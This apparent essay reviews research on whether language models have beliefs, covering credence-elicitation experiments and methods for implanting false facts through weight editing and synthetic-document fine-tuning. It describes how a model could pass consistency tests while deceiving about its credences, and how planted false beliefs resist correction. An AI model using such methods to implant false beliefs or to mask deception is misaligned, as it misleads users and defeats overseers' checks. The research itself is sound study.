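The philosopher Robert Nozick put the objection in terms of Martians so good at physics that they could predict our every movement from our atoms. They would have no use for beliefs, so it might seem that we have beliefs only for less intelligent observers. Dennett answers that these Martians would miss a real pattern. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he dials to order 500 shares in General Motors. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, and the Martians wouldn't know what those ways have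 in common.

With language models, researchers are in nearly the same position as the Martians. To predict what a model will do, they can copy it, give the copy the same context and see what it does, without ascribing any beliefs to it. If they also remove the randomness from its choice of words, the prediction can be almost perfect. Running a copy is a more practical alternative to the intentional stance than any we have for people.

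Dennett's answer still applies. Running a copy of the agent shows only what it will do with one exact prompt. If we attribute to it the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, we can predict roughly what it will do with thousands of prompts that nobody has written yet, and explain why asking in French would make no difference. We also know what to change if we want it to act differently. But a copy does let us test these predictions far more easily than predictions about people, and researchers have begun to do so.

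*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test of whether a pattern is in the system or supplied by the interpreter, based on how difficult it is to interpret the system faithfully as showing the pattern. If the pattern is in the system, a short program should be able to translate the system's physical states into it. With enough ingenuity, someone could interpret the lectern as playing chess, but the interpretation would have to contain all the moves. An interpretation of a booking agent can be much simpler, because it consists mostly of reading what the agent writes and checking which hotel it books.

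## Experiments on whether inferred beliefs predict what models do

On the instrumental account, a belief is worth ascribing to a model only if doing so helps predict what the model does. Several groups have tested this by inferring a model's beliefs from some of its outputs and checking whether those beliefs predict others. They mostly work with credences, because decision theory specifies exactly what someone with a given credence should choose.

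### Reading a credence from choices

The philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out the basic method in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. He treated a degree of belief as one of the causes of action. He compared it to a time interval, which has no precise meaning until someone specifies how to measure it (quoted in Bradley 2004, *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*).

Any such measure has to separate what people believe from what they want. In an example from the textbook chapter *Ramsey and Savage*, a roommate turns down a bet on Duke's team for another bet that pays $5 more if won. The roommate may doubt that Duke will win, or may just need the extra $5.

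Ramsey's way round this starts with something the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as whether a coin lands heads. Suppose a woman would rather have a holiday in Paris than one in Rome. One ticket gives her Paris if the coin lands heads and Rome if it lands tails, and another ticket does the reverse. If she is indifferent between the tickets, and her credence in heads is p, then

p × U(Paris) + (1 − p) × U(Rome) = p × U(Rome) + (1 − p) × U(Paris)

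where U is the value she places on each holiday. She values the two holidays differently, so the equation holds only if p is 0.5, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* show.

We can now use the coin to measure how much she wants each outcome. Give Rome a value of 0 and Paris a value of 1. If she is equally happy with a certain trip to Madrid and a coin toss between Paris and Rome, Madrid is worth 0.5 to her. If she is equally happy with Barcelona and a coin toss between Madrid and Paris, Barcelona is worth 0.75. We can then use these values to work out her credence in anything else. If she is equally happy with a certain trip to Barcelona and a ticket that gives her Paris if a particular horse wins and Rome if it loses, her credence that the horse will win is 0.75. Philosophers have since refined the procedure, and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*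 offers a version that doesn't need a special proposition like the one about the coin.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a more general result, which the computer scientist Bryan Wilder explains in a blog post. Agents whose preferences are coherent enough must act as if they were maximising the expected value of some set of goals, according to some set of probabilities. We can call those probabilities their beliefs. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* points out that the agents needn't calculate expected value or even have the concept.

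An agent's real beliefs could therefore differ from the probabilities that fit her choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* raise this possibility, but suggest that the best explanation for the fit is usually that she has those beliefs. An interpretationist would say that her real beliefs are just the probabilities that fit her choices.

### A bet at two to one

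For example, a chatbot says there is a 40 per cent chance that a patient has kidney disease. Someone then offers it a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. With a credence of p, the bet is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is positive when p is above one third. At 0.4 the bet is worth 0.2 points, so the chatbot should accept.

If it declines, we can't tell why from the refusal alone. Perhaps the 40 per cent was just plausible text, unconnected to anything else the chatbot does. But it might have a credence of 0.4 and be unusually wary of losses, its training might have discouraged it from gambling on people's health, or it might have no interest in points.

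Offering real money wouldn't help, for the reasons Herrmann and Levinstein gave. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), Khurram Yamin, Wilder and colleagues add that it is hard to justify assuming that a language model has any particular goal.

Models are easier to study than people in other ways. Asking a person for a probability may influence her later choice, but researchers can ask a model for the probability in one conversation and the choice in another. They can also offer a model the same bet many times and measure how often it accepts.

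### Testing beliefs without assuming a goal

Yamin and colleagues use these advantages to avoid guessing a model's preferences. They ask whether *any* fixed set of preferences would make sense of its decisions, given the probabilities it states.

They don't require the model to be perfectly rational. Their agents choose the probability q of taking each action so as to maximise

(the sum of q × expected value over all the actions) − C

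where C is a cost that depends on the whole set of probabilities. Different costs describe different departures from perfect rationality. One makes the agent choose partly at random, though still favouring better actions. Another makes it reluctant to abandon its default behaviour, which is how developers often train chatbots. The preferences may depend on what the agent does and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the rest of the patient's description. Without this restriction, we could explain every decision by saying that the agent just likes making that decision about that patient, and it wouldn't need any beliefs.

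If such an agent reports its credences honestly, its reports and decisions must meet two conditions. The first is that the stated probability must be *sufficient*, meaning that it contains everything the agent knows about the outcome that affects its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, and 30 of them turn out to have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 patients. If it has only the 30 per cent estimate to go on, about 12 of those 40 should be ill. If 18 are ill, the model used information about who was ill that it left out of its report.

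The stated probability must also be *action-guiding*, meaning that the model's choices shift in the right direction as the probability changes. For each action, let d be how much better that action is if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. Diagnosing the disease has a high d, diagnosing its absence has a low d, and declining to decide probably falls in between. As the stated probability rises, the average d of the model's choices should rise too. The researchers don't know the model's values for d, so they check whether any values satisfy this condition and record a violation only if none do.

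Yamin and colleagues prove that honest agents of this kind always meet both conditions and that, with a slightly looser definition of the cost, any model that meets both is indistinguishable from some such agent that really has the stated credences. So nobody could design a stricter test from the same data without looking inside the model or assuming something about its goals. Both conditions are needed. An agent that reports random numbers and makes random decisions passes the sufficiency test, because its decisions contain no information missing from its reports.

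### Four medical tasks

The researchers applied the tests to diagnoses of heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in babies. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from real patient data, and the other two sets came from probability models built by a pediatric specialist. The researchers sampled 200 cases for each task and asked each question five times. The language models they tested were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with either minimal or high reasoning. Each model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

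To measure how much information the stated probabilities left out, they trained a program to predict whether each patient was ill, first from the stated probability alone and then from both the probability and the model's decision. They recorded how much adding the decision reduced the program's squared error.

| Model | Average fall in error | Fall in error for heart disease | Tasks where the probability clearly guided action |
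|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 18.4% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 9.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 22.4% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 14.6% | 2 of 4 |

In a separate statistical test, all 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency condition. The discrepancies were small on average for the strongest models, as Yamin and colleagues say, but heart disease was a considerable exception and accounts for nearly all of DeepSeek's average. Adjusting the stated probabilities to match how often patients were ill didn't fix the problem, so the models were not just using the wrong scale.

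Noise may explain some of the missing information. When the researchers repeated a question, a model's stated probability typically varied by about 0.1. If a model has a stable credence of 0.4 but reports 0.3 in one conversation and 0.5 in another, its decision will provide information about the credence that a single report doesn't. The model would then fail the sufficiency test without concealing anything.

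The models did better on the other condition, that choices should shift with the stated probability. They clearly met it in nine combinations, and only Llama's decisions about fever violated it. The evidence was inconclusive in the other six, including diabetes for all four models.

The researchers also tried to give the models an incentive to answer honestly by telling them that each probability would be scored by its squared distance from the truth. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers changed about as much as they did when the researchers asked the same question again. Llama's changed by 0.22, more than twice its usual variation. The stronger models may already have been reporting honestly, or the score may have made no difference to them.

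The models' credences were not especially coherent. They all broke a rule of probability by more than a simple statistical program did, including the models whose decisions fitted their stated credences fairly well.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

If a model's reports are noisy, it makes sense to infer its belief from many outputs instead of treating one report as the belief. Wilder and the economist Alex Smolin infer beliefs this way in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, published in September 2026. They call the inferred belief a latent belief because nobody observes it directly.

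They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains:

- In kidney disease screening, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has the disease. One example is a 70-year-old man with no history of diabetes or high blood pressure.
- In Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the secret werewolves among them, the model reads what one player has seen so far and judges whether another player is a werewolf.
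- In scientific forecasting, the model reads about two versions of a survey experiment and predicts which will produce the higher average response.

For each case, the researchers asked for 16 outputs in separate conversations. In three, the model stated how likely the outcome was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 were decisions. One answered a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and 12 covered four thresholds, each expressed in three ways.

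| Act if the probability is at least | The same choice as a bet | The same choice as a cost |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | Win 2 points or lose 1 | Missing a case is 2 times as bad as a false alarm |
| 20% | Win 4 points or lose 1 | Missing a case is 4 times as bad |
| 10% | Win 9 points or lose 1 | Missing a case is 9 times as bad |
| 5% | Win 19 points or lose 1 | Missing a case is 19 times as bad |

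Someone who only wants the best average result should make the same choice across each row.

### How the latent belief works

Smolin and Wilder represent the latent belief as a number z between 0 and 1. They assume that the probabilities a model states will be scattered around z. For decisions, they use an equation that can be written as

L(yes) = β × [L(z) − L(t)]

where L(p), the log-odds of p, is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The threshold t is the belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. The number β measures how sharply it switches from one to the other.

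For the bet at two to one, t should be one third. If β is 4, a model with a latent belief of 0.4 will accept the bet 76 per cent of the time, and one with a latent belief of 0.2 will accept it only 6 per cent. If β is 1, the figures are 57 and 33 per cent, so the belief is much less useful for predicting the choice.

The researchers estimated t and β from the data for each type of decision, but they required β to be positive, so a stronger belief that the patient is ill can never make the model less likely to screen. They also assumed that the 16 outputs are related only through z. Without such restrictions, a single number could encode any pattern of behaviour if the equations were complicated enough.

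They fitted the equations to some of the cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. They measured success by concordance and by the share of the variation in responses that the predictions explained. Concordance is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order when the model responded to them differently, and guessing would score 0.5.

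For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation. Scores broadly followed general ability, and less capable models scored much lower. As z rose, the weaker models' choices became only somewhat more likely, while the strongest models came close to switching at a single threshold.

Smolin and Wilder then added a second latent number, which could have captured, for example, a willingness to take risks that varied from case to case independently of the model's belief. Adding this number or using more flexible equations made almost no difference to the predictions for any model in any domain.

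### New questions and new subjects

A statistical program might predict a model's decisions just by learning which of the model's answers tend to go together. To rule this out, the researchers tested the equations on kinds of question not used to fit them. They fitted the equations to two of the three ways of presenting a choice and predicted decisions in the third, for example fitting to thresholds and costs and predicting bets. They also fitted the equations to two domains and predicted decisions in the third. For these tests they took t from the prompt instead of estimating it for each question.

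For the strongest models, concordance, a measure of ranking, was close to 1, and the predictions explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation, even when both the domain and the presentation were new. This is the study's most impressive result, because a rule such as "it recommends screening for patients over 65" might predict decisions about kidneys as well as a latent belief does, but it can't predict whether the model will bet that Jamie is a werewolf. Predictions for weaker models deteriorated much more. Even for the strong models, the predictions explained less of the variation in Werewolf when the researchers inferred z from the reports alone.

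Asking a chatbot 16 questions to find out what it believes is impractical. For the best models, a single stated probability provided more than 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. This is compatible with Yamin and colleagues' finding that stated probabilities omit some of the information behind a decision, because a probability can do that and still predict the decision well.

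Smolin and Wilder repeated the sufficiency test with the latent belief in place of the stated probability. For highly capable models, the decision added very little information about the true outcome, with violations below 5 per cent in relative terms. But they inferred the latent belief from all 16 outputs, including the decision they were testing, which makes the test easier to pass than one based on a report from a separate conversation.

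The estimated thresholds help to explain why some models' choices seem to contradict the probabilities they report. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent choice in another form. At odds of two to one, for example, a model should accept a bet if it believes the chance of winning is above one third. If its threshold is 0.5 instead, it will decline the bet even when it reports a 40 per cent chance of winning. We could still predict its choices from its belief if we knew its threshold. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief that don't correspond exactly to probabilities. These effects largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they compare.

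### Models that bet against themselves

Earlier results were much less favourable. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that they often acted against their stated confidence.

The researchers first checked that the models understood betting. They offered each model $100 to bet on a fair coin in a market that priced heads at 25 per cent. A bettor who wants the highest average return should put everything on heads. GPT-4o and both Gemini models did that. Only Gemma 2 9B, one of the smallest models, bet on the wrong side.

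They then used real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether one of the leading AI companies would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They asked for each model's confidence, showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that gives an event 70 per cent when the market gives it 50 should bet that the event will happen. No model bet in line with its stated confidence more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet against theirs more often than not.

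When Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximising money to maximising its logarithm, which penalises large losses more heavily, the models chose the same side about 90 per cent of the time. Something other than the confidence the researchers had measured was therefore guiding their bets fairly consistently.

The market's probability might account for some of the mismatches, since it is evidence about the event. A sensible forecaster might move her estimate partway towards it, which would justify a smaller bet on the same side. If she adopted the market's estimate completely, she would have no reason to prefer either side. Updating on the market seems unlikely to account for a model that is wrong most of the time.

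Pal and colleagues found smaller mismatches in other experiments. In one, they asked models trivia questions and let them use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. Models generally searched more when their confidence was lower, but the relationship was only moderate, and close to zero for some combinations of model and measure. In another, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o was fairly good at defending the answers it was confident in and giving up the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no better at this than much smaller models.

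Whether a model acted on its confidence correlated only weakly with its calibration (an average rank correlation of 0.17) and more strongly with its accuracy at the task (0.51). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch when wrong answers are penalized. The models' stated confidence was informative enough for them to use in deciding when to decline a question, but they kept answering and lost points they could have saved.

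### Why the results differ

Pal and colleagues suspect that their results arose partly because they measured confidence badly and partly because the models had no fixed confidence to measure. The first explanation has some support, because the results depended on how they measured confidence. Asking a model the same question many times and counting its answers gave an estimate that matched its behaviour better (0.61, where 1 is perfect) than asking it to state a number (0.36).

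Differences between the experiments probably also matter. Smolin and Wilder told models to reason before every answer and gave them the evidence they needed, such as a patient's profile. In the Metaculus experiment, models had to form a view about the future from what they had learned in training, and one of the measures used only the probability of a single token, "T" or "F". As we saw earlier, models were also more coherent when the evidence was in the prompt.

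The two studies also count different things as a mismatch. Pal and colleagues work out the best bet from the model's stated confidence and compare it with the bet the model makes, so a model with an unusually high threshold for betting looks inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder estimate the threshold, so the same model can look quite consistent. Their approach seems better for deciding whether a model has a belief, but the mismatch still matters to a user who has read "40 per cent" and wants to know what the model will do next.

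Finally, the newer study used better models, and predictability rose with ability. This is a good reason not to apply the GPT-4o results to the models of late 2026, but it doesn't show that they would pass the Metaculus test, which requires a model to hold a credence without any evidence in the prompt.

### What a passing model might be hiding

On the instrumental account, passing these tests does much to justify ascribing beliefs to a model. We could also perfectly predict the recommendations of a simple risk calculator that advised screening whenever the risk it reported was above 10 per cent, but, like the thermostat, it is better described by that short rule. We have no such rule for a model that can also play Werewolf.

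The tests are also poor at detecting lies. Yamin and colleagues compare passing to surviving an attempt at refutation, and accept that a sophisticated enough deceiver would pass. But a simple deceiver would pass too. A model that always reported half its real credence but acted on the full credence would meet both of their conditions. Each report would correspond to exactly one credence, so it would contain all the model's information, and the model's choices would shift with the report as they should.

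Smolin and Wilder's thresholds could expose this model. When told to act at a probability of one third, it would start acting when its stated probability was only about 17 per cent. But the thresholds couldn't expose a model whose actions were also deceptive. A model could protect Jamie by reporting a low probability that Jamie is a werewolf, declining every bet on it and voting to spare Jamie. The researchers would predict all its answers correctly, but the low latent belief they inferred would be the one the model was pretending to have.

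The results are still worth taking seriously, because pretending consistently across 16 separate conversations is difficult, and nothing in these experiments suggests that any model did it or had a reason to. Pretence becomes a problem when researchers use such tests to check a model they already suspect of deception. They would need situations in which pretending works against the model's goals, which brings back the problem of finding out what those goals are.

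### From single decisions to long tasks

Each decision in Yamin's and Smolin's experiments concerns one unknown fact and takes one step. By contrast, an agent that spends hours on a programming project makes thousands of decisions, many of which change what it sees next. Smolin and Wilder say that testing beliefs in other kinds of task is an important next step.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through a maze drawn in text, pick up a key and use it to open a door on the way to a goal. At every step the model saw the whole maze but not its earlier moves. The researchers used probes to estimate where the model represented itself as being and whether it represented itself as having the key, and they inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They could then calculate how much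 worse each move was than the best move given the model's apparent beliefs.

They call this loss the belief-action gap. The gap was about 43 per cent smaller when the model reasoned before moving than when they forced it to move immediately. In three cases they describe, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

Such a case is awkward for the instrumental account. If we say the model believes the way is blocked, we predict its report but not its move, and if we say it believes the way is clear, we predict only the move. People make slips like this too, and we usually explain them by inattention instead of changing our view of what the person believes. That explanation is reasonable if the slips are rare, but the more common they are, the less the belief helps us predict behavior.

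The size of the gap is uncertain because the measurements were rough. After the model had reasoned, the probe identified its exact position in only 13 per cent of situations not seen in training. The inferred values predicted 45 per cent of its moves, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among the four directions. Some of the model's apparent failures to act on its beliefs may therefore be measurement errors.

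A model's beliefs can also change during a longer task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* tested whether models could predict their own success. All of them were overconfident, and several leading models became more so as they worked through multi-step tasks. A credence inferred at the start of a task may therefore be out of date by the middle.

Even for single decisions, these methods work best when a model is uncertain. A model that is almost sure the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and one that is only fairly sure should both accept every bet in Smolin and Wilder's table. Their answers would show that they act as though the tower were in Paris, but not how firmly they believe it or how much else depends on the belief. To find that out, researchers would have to try to change the belief and see what else changed.

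## What implanted false facts show about belief

Several groups have tested how much depends on a model's belief by editing or training the model to treat a false statement, called an implanted fact, as true.

A false fact tests belief better than a true one. A model that plans a good day around the Eiffel Tower in Paris may be repeating travel guides from its training text. No guide describes a day at the Eiffel Tower in Rome, so a model that plans one has to work some of it out from the implanted fact. Asking the model where the tower is proves little, because researchers trained it to say Rome. They therefore check whether it draws conclusions from the fact, acts on it and defends it when challenged. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an online post, gives the example of a new planet. A model that comes to believe astronomers discovered one in 2025 should also become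 more confident that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method used to edit a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Budding cites this edit as evidence of tacit knowledge.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first looked for where a model recalls a fact. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled the model's internal activity for the landmark's name. Across 1,000 facts, this lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the original activity one piece at a time. Restoring a single vector in a middle layer, at the end of the name, recovered 8.7 points.

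The edit changes a matrix of weights, W, in a middle layer of the model. Part of this layer multiplies W by an input vector k, and Meng and colleagues treat the multiplication as a kind of lookup. The input k stands for the Eiffel Tower, and the output Wk carries what the model has learned about it. They search for an output v that makes the model output that the tower is in Rome but hardly affects how it continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower. They then calculate new weights W′ for which W′k = v, changing the outputs for other inputs as little as possible.

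On a standard set of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time after an edit. But the edits worked in only one direction, so a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may not include it when asked to list landmarks in Rome.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) examines how this edit changes a model's features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of text. After the edit, features for Roman history, mythology and the Church appeared, and features for French history disappeared. The edit therefore changes more than the last word of a sentence. But one of the new features responds most strongly to a passage about rival popes in Rome and Avignon, which is unrelated to the tower's location, so the edit may have linked the tower's name to anything associated with the word "Rome".

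### What should follow from the move

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested the logical consequences of 5,000 edits. For the Eiffel Tower, their approach would lead to questions like these:

- Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? (The answer should change.)
- Where is the Iron Lady, as the French call the tower? (The answer should change.)
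- In which city is the most famous tower by Gustave Eiffel's company? (The answer should change.)
- How tall is the Eiffel Tower? (The answer should stay the same.)

In tests on five models, three editing methods were good at changing a fact but often failed to change what follows from it. Larger models did better, and edits to facts about well-known subjects led to more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best. This is a problem for treating correct inferences as proof of belief, because a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" in its prompt may only be treating it as a premise without believing it.

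It is also unclear what a consistent model should say. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) has raters judge whole passages, and one of its examples describes the Champ de Mars, a park in Paris, as near the Eiffel Tower. The passage gets a good mark for keeping the park in Paris, although it puts the tower back there too. If the tower is in Rome, engineers may have moved it there, or Eiffel may have built it there originally. These histories have different consequences for the park, and the edit doesn't determine which is true.

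These experiments used models that were weak by current standards, and researchers who want to change what a model believes have since mostly switched to a method that supplies the new claim along with its surrounding context.

### Training on an invented world

In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers train a model on thousands of generated texts that presuppose the false fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to convince Llama 3.3 70B, a chatbot model, of claims such as that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F):

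1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting evidence and consequences.
2. A language model generated 40,000 documents set in that world, such as textbook passages, news articles and academic papers, and then revised them.
3. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the chatbot to predict the text, as in pretraining.

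The documents totaled about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 per fact. The long description deals with the problem of the Champ de Mars. For instance, a different law of gravity might change the length of a year, and the description can specify whether it does.

The variety of the training documents mattered a great deal. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of the description of the false fact, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on questions that required inference. Training on varied documents in English also changed the model's answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

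### How deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues use *belief depth* to mean the extent to which an implanted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge, and they measure it in three ways. The first is generality, or whether the model uses the fact where it is only indirectly relevant. For a fact about oven temperature, they might ask the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The second is robustness, which they test by telling the model that it was trained on something false, asking it to find the mistake in a text that states the fact, or having another model argue against the fact for four turns. The third is whether truth probes classify the fact as true.

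They compared synthetic documents with two other methods, prompting and AlphaEdit, on 24 false facts. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the most effective one. AlphaEdit is a successor to Meng and colleagues' method.

Editing did badly on nearly everything. Prompting and document training both led the model to use most of the facts in related tasks, but only document training produced beliefs that survived a challenge. One of the false facts was that Kansas voted 52 to 48 per cent in August 2022 to remove abortion rights from the state constitution. Voters actually rejected the amendment. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. The prompted and edited models answered that the amendment had failed. The model trained on documents answered that it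 had passed, and gave the margin.

In another test, the models were given a text containing the claim and asked what was false in it. The prompted model's output correctly stated that 59 per cent had voted against the amendment, so the true result had been available to it throughout. The model trained on documents produced a muddled objection about a six-week abortion ban and repeated the false claim that the amendment had passed.

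More time to reason made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between the implanted claim and the true one while reasoning at most 10 per cent of the time. When reasoning about baking cakes, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

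### Plausible and implausible facts

The results depended heavily on how plausible the false fact was. The "strict probe" in this table is a harder test than an ordinary truth probe.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Belief under challenge | Result of the strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Mostly held | Failed to detect any |
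| Event before the data ends | Kansas approved the amendment | Mostly held | Failed to detect 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical claim | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected them |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Detected them |

An ordinary probe classified most of the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same for prompted models, even though those models abandoned the implanted facts under pressure. Lampinen and colleagues' experiments suggest this is because a truth direction can change with the role the context sets up.

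For the strict test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and included 20 more facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. If even this probe classifies an implanted falsehood as true, the model represents it much as it represents what it learned in the ordinary way.

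Detection is harder to interpret because the generated documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seemed to rely partly on whether a statement was about something normal. A model could represent a claim as surprising and still believe it, as many people do with facts about quantum physics.

### How implanted beliefs differ from ordinary ones

Models trained on synthetic documents tend to bring up the implanted fact when it isn't relevant, whereas people rarely mention baking temperatures unless someone is baking. After training on false claims about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the disease ALS, a model brought the drug up when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing web pages into the training data reduces this tendency, as does teaching the model to associate the synthetic documents with a special marker at the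 start of each one.

The training may also disturb knowledge unrelated to the fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things such as Hogwarts and an invented substance called orrenite were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about a single false fact had become worse at telling the difference. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) studies the alternative of teaching the fact through continued pretraining and then transferring the weight change to the chatbot.

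The most striking difference is in how the model responds to evidence. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and this hardly changed what the model believed. They also began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The model still came to believe all but the egregious facts, although it could easily recognise the documents as false when asked. A person who read 40,000 articles with that notice at the top would probably conclude that they were part of an experiment. Training seems to produce belief through consistent repetition, and the trustworthiness of the source seems to matter little.

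Evidence in the context has a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned the true account, models often abandoned the implanted fact. But for most kinds of fact, a search that returned the false account moved the original model about as far in the other direction. In this respect, an implanted belief is no weaker than the model's ordinary knowledge, which an authoritative-looking web page can also override.

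### Four verdicts on one fact

The model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law uses that law to solve physics problems, and the law even affects its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to criticise a text that states the law, the model can identify it as false. The model therefore believes the law under some definitions of belief but not under others.

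| Definition | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and coherent answer | It states the law when asked, but rejects it when checking a text | Confident, but not coherent |
| Internal representation of truth | Probes can tell egregious implanted facts from true ones | Probably no belief |
| Disposition to act | It uses the law in calculations, but abandons it under scrutiny | Partial belief |
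| Best prediction of behaviour | The belief predicts its calculations, but not its criticism | Belief useful only for some predictions |

Under the act-as-if definition from the war game, the model would count as believing in an inverse cube law for any single physics problem, since it calculates as though it had observed one. Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief\* are harder to meet, because the model must also rarely deny the proposition.

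On the instrumental account, there is a strong alternative to saying that the model believes the inverse cube law. The description "it uses the inverse cube law unless someone asks whether the law is true" is nearly as short, and it also predicts the model's criticism of the law. A similar rule would make the wrong prediction for the Kansas amendment, because that model repeats the claim when asked to check it. The instrumental and dispositional accounts both support ascribing that belief. Only the representational account might not, depending on whether the Kansas claim was one of the two earlier events that the strict probe detected.

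A physics student who had memorised the wrong formula might also use it in her own homework and notice the mistake when checking someone else's. We would say she believed the formula until then. But the model's weights don't change when it detects the mistake, so it will use the inverse cube law again in the next conversation.

### Whether the model is playing along

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model trained on documents about an invented world has only learned to play along with that world. They compared it with a model that they had told to pretend. The pretending model gave the false answers to direct questions, but did poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning.

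They then created situations in which acting on the false fact would cause real harm. Developers train chatbots to avoid harm, so a model that is only pretending has a reason to stop. The pretending model gave far fewer false answers in these situations than the model trained on documents, at least for subtle claims and events before the end of its training data. This is better evidence than more questioning, because keeping up the pretence would conflict with another of the model's goals. It still relies on an assumption about those goals, and Smith and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model doesn't make its motives any easier to establish.

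Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on conversations with a system prompt that labeled the facts as false and instructed the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model gave the true answers again. The notices on the synthetic documents did not produce this return to the truth for plausible facts, so labeling the material as false does not seem to be enough to make a model learn only to pretend.

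The model might also have acquired a reflex rather than a belief. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, which it probably does without trying to make Alice believe anything. Such a reflex ought to be easy to disrupt, but adding up to ten distracting clauses to a question did not weaken the implanted beliefs. A reflex triggered by the words "cake" and "temperature" would also not explain the model's estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs.

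Sutradhar and Roger tried to get a single model to believe any fact stated in a marked part of its prompt, which is a harder problem. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact. They then gave the model new false facts, such as that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They counted a response as a success only if it agreed with the fact without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The beliefs were less resistant to argument than those implanted by training on a single fact.

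Behaviour can't show whether such a model believes the fact or is just following it, so they also translated activity in the model's middle layers into the words it points towards, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words came up often when the original model had a false fact in its prompt, but rarely in the trained model. This is evidence against the possibility that the trained model keeps representing the fact as false. It is weaker evidence against skilled pretence, since an actor who knows her part well needn't keep thinking that it is fiction.

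The researchers then rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt, and its scores rose further on most tests. A test of belief is much less informative after a model has been trained to pass it, and the researchers acknowledge that this model may have learned only to avoid mentioning where the fact came from.

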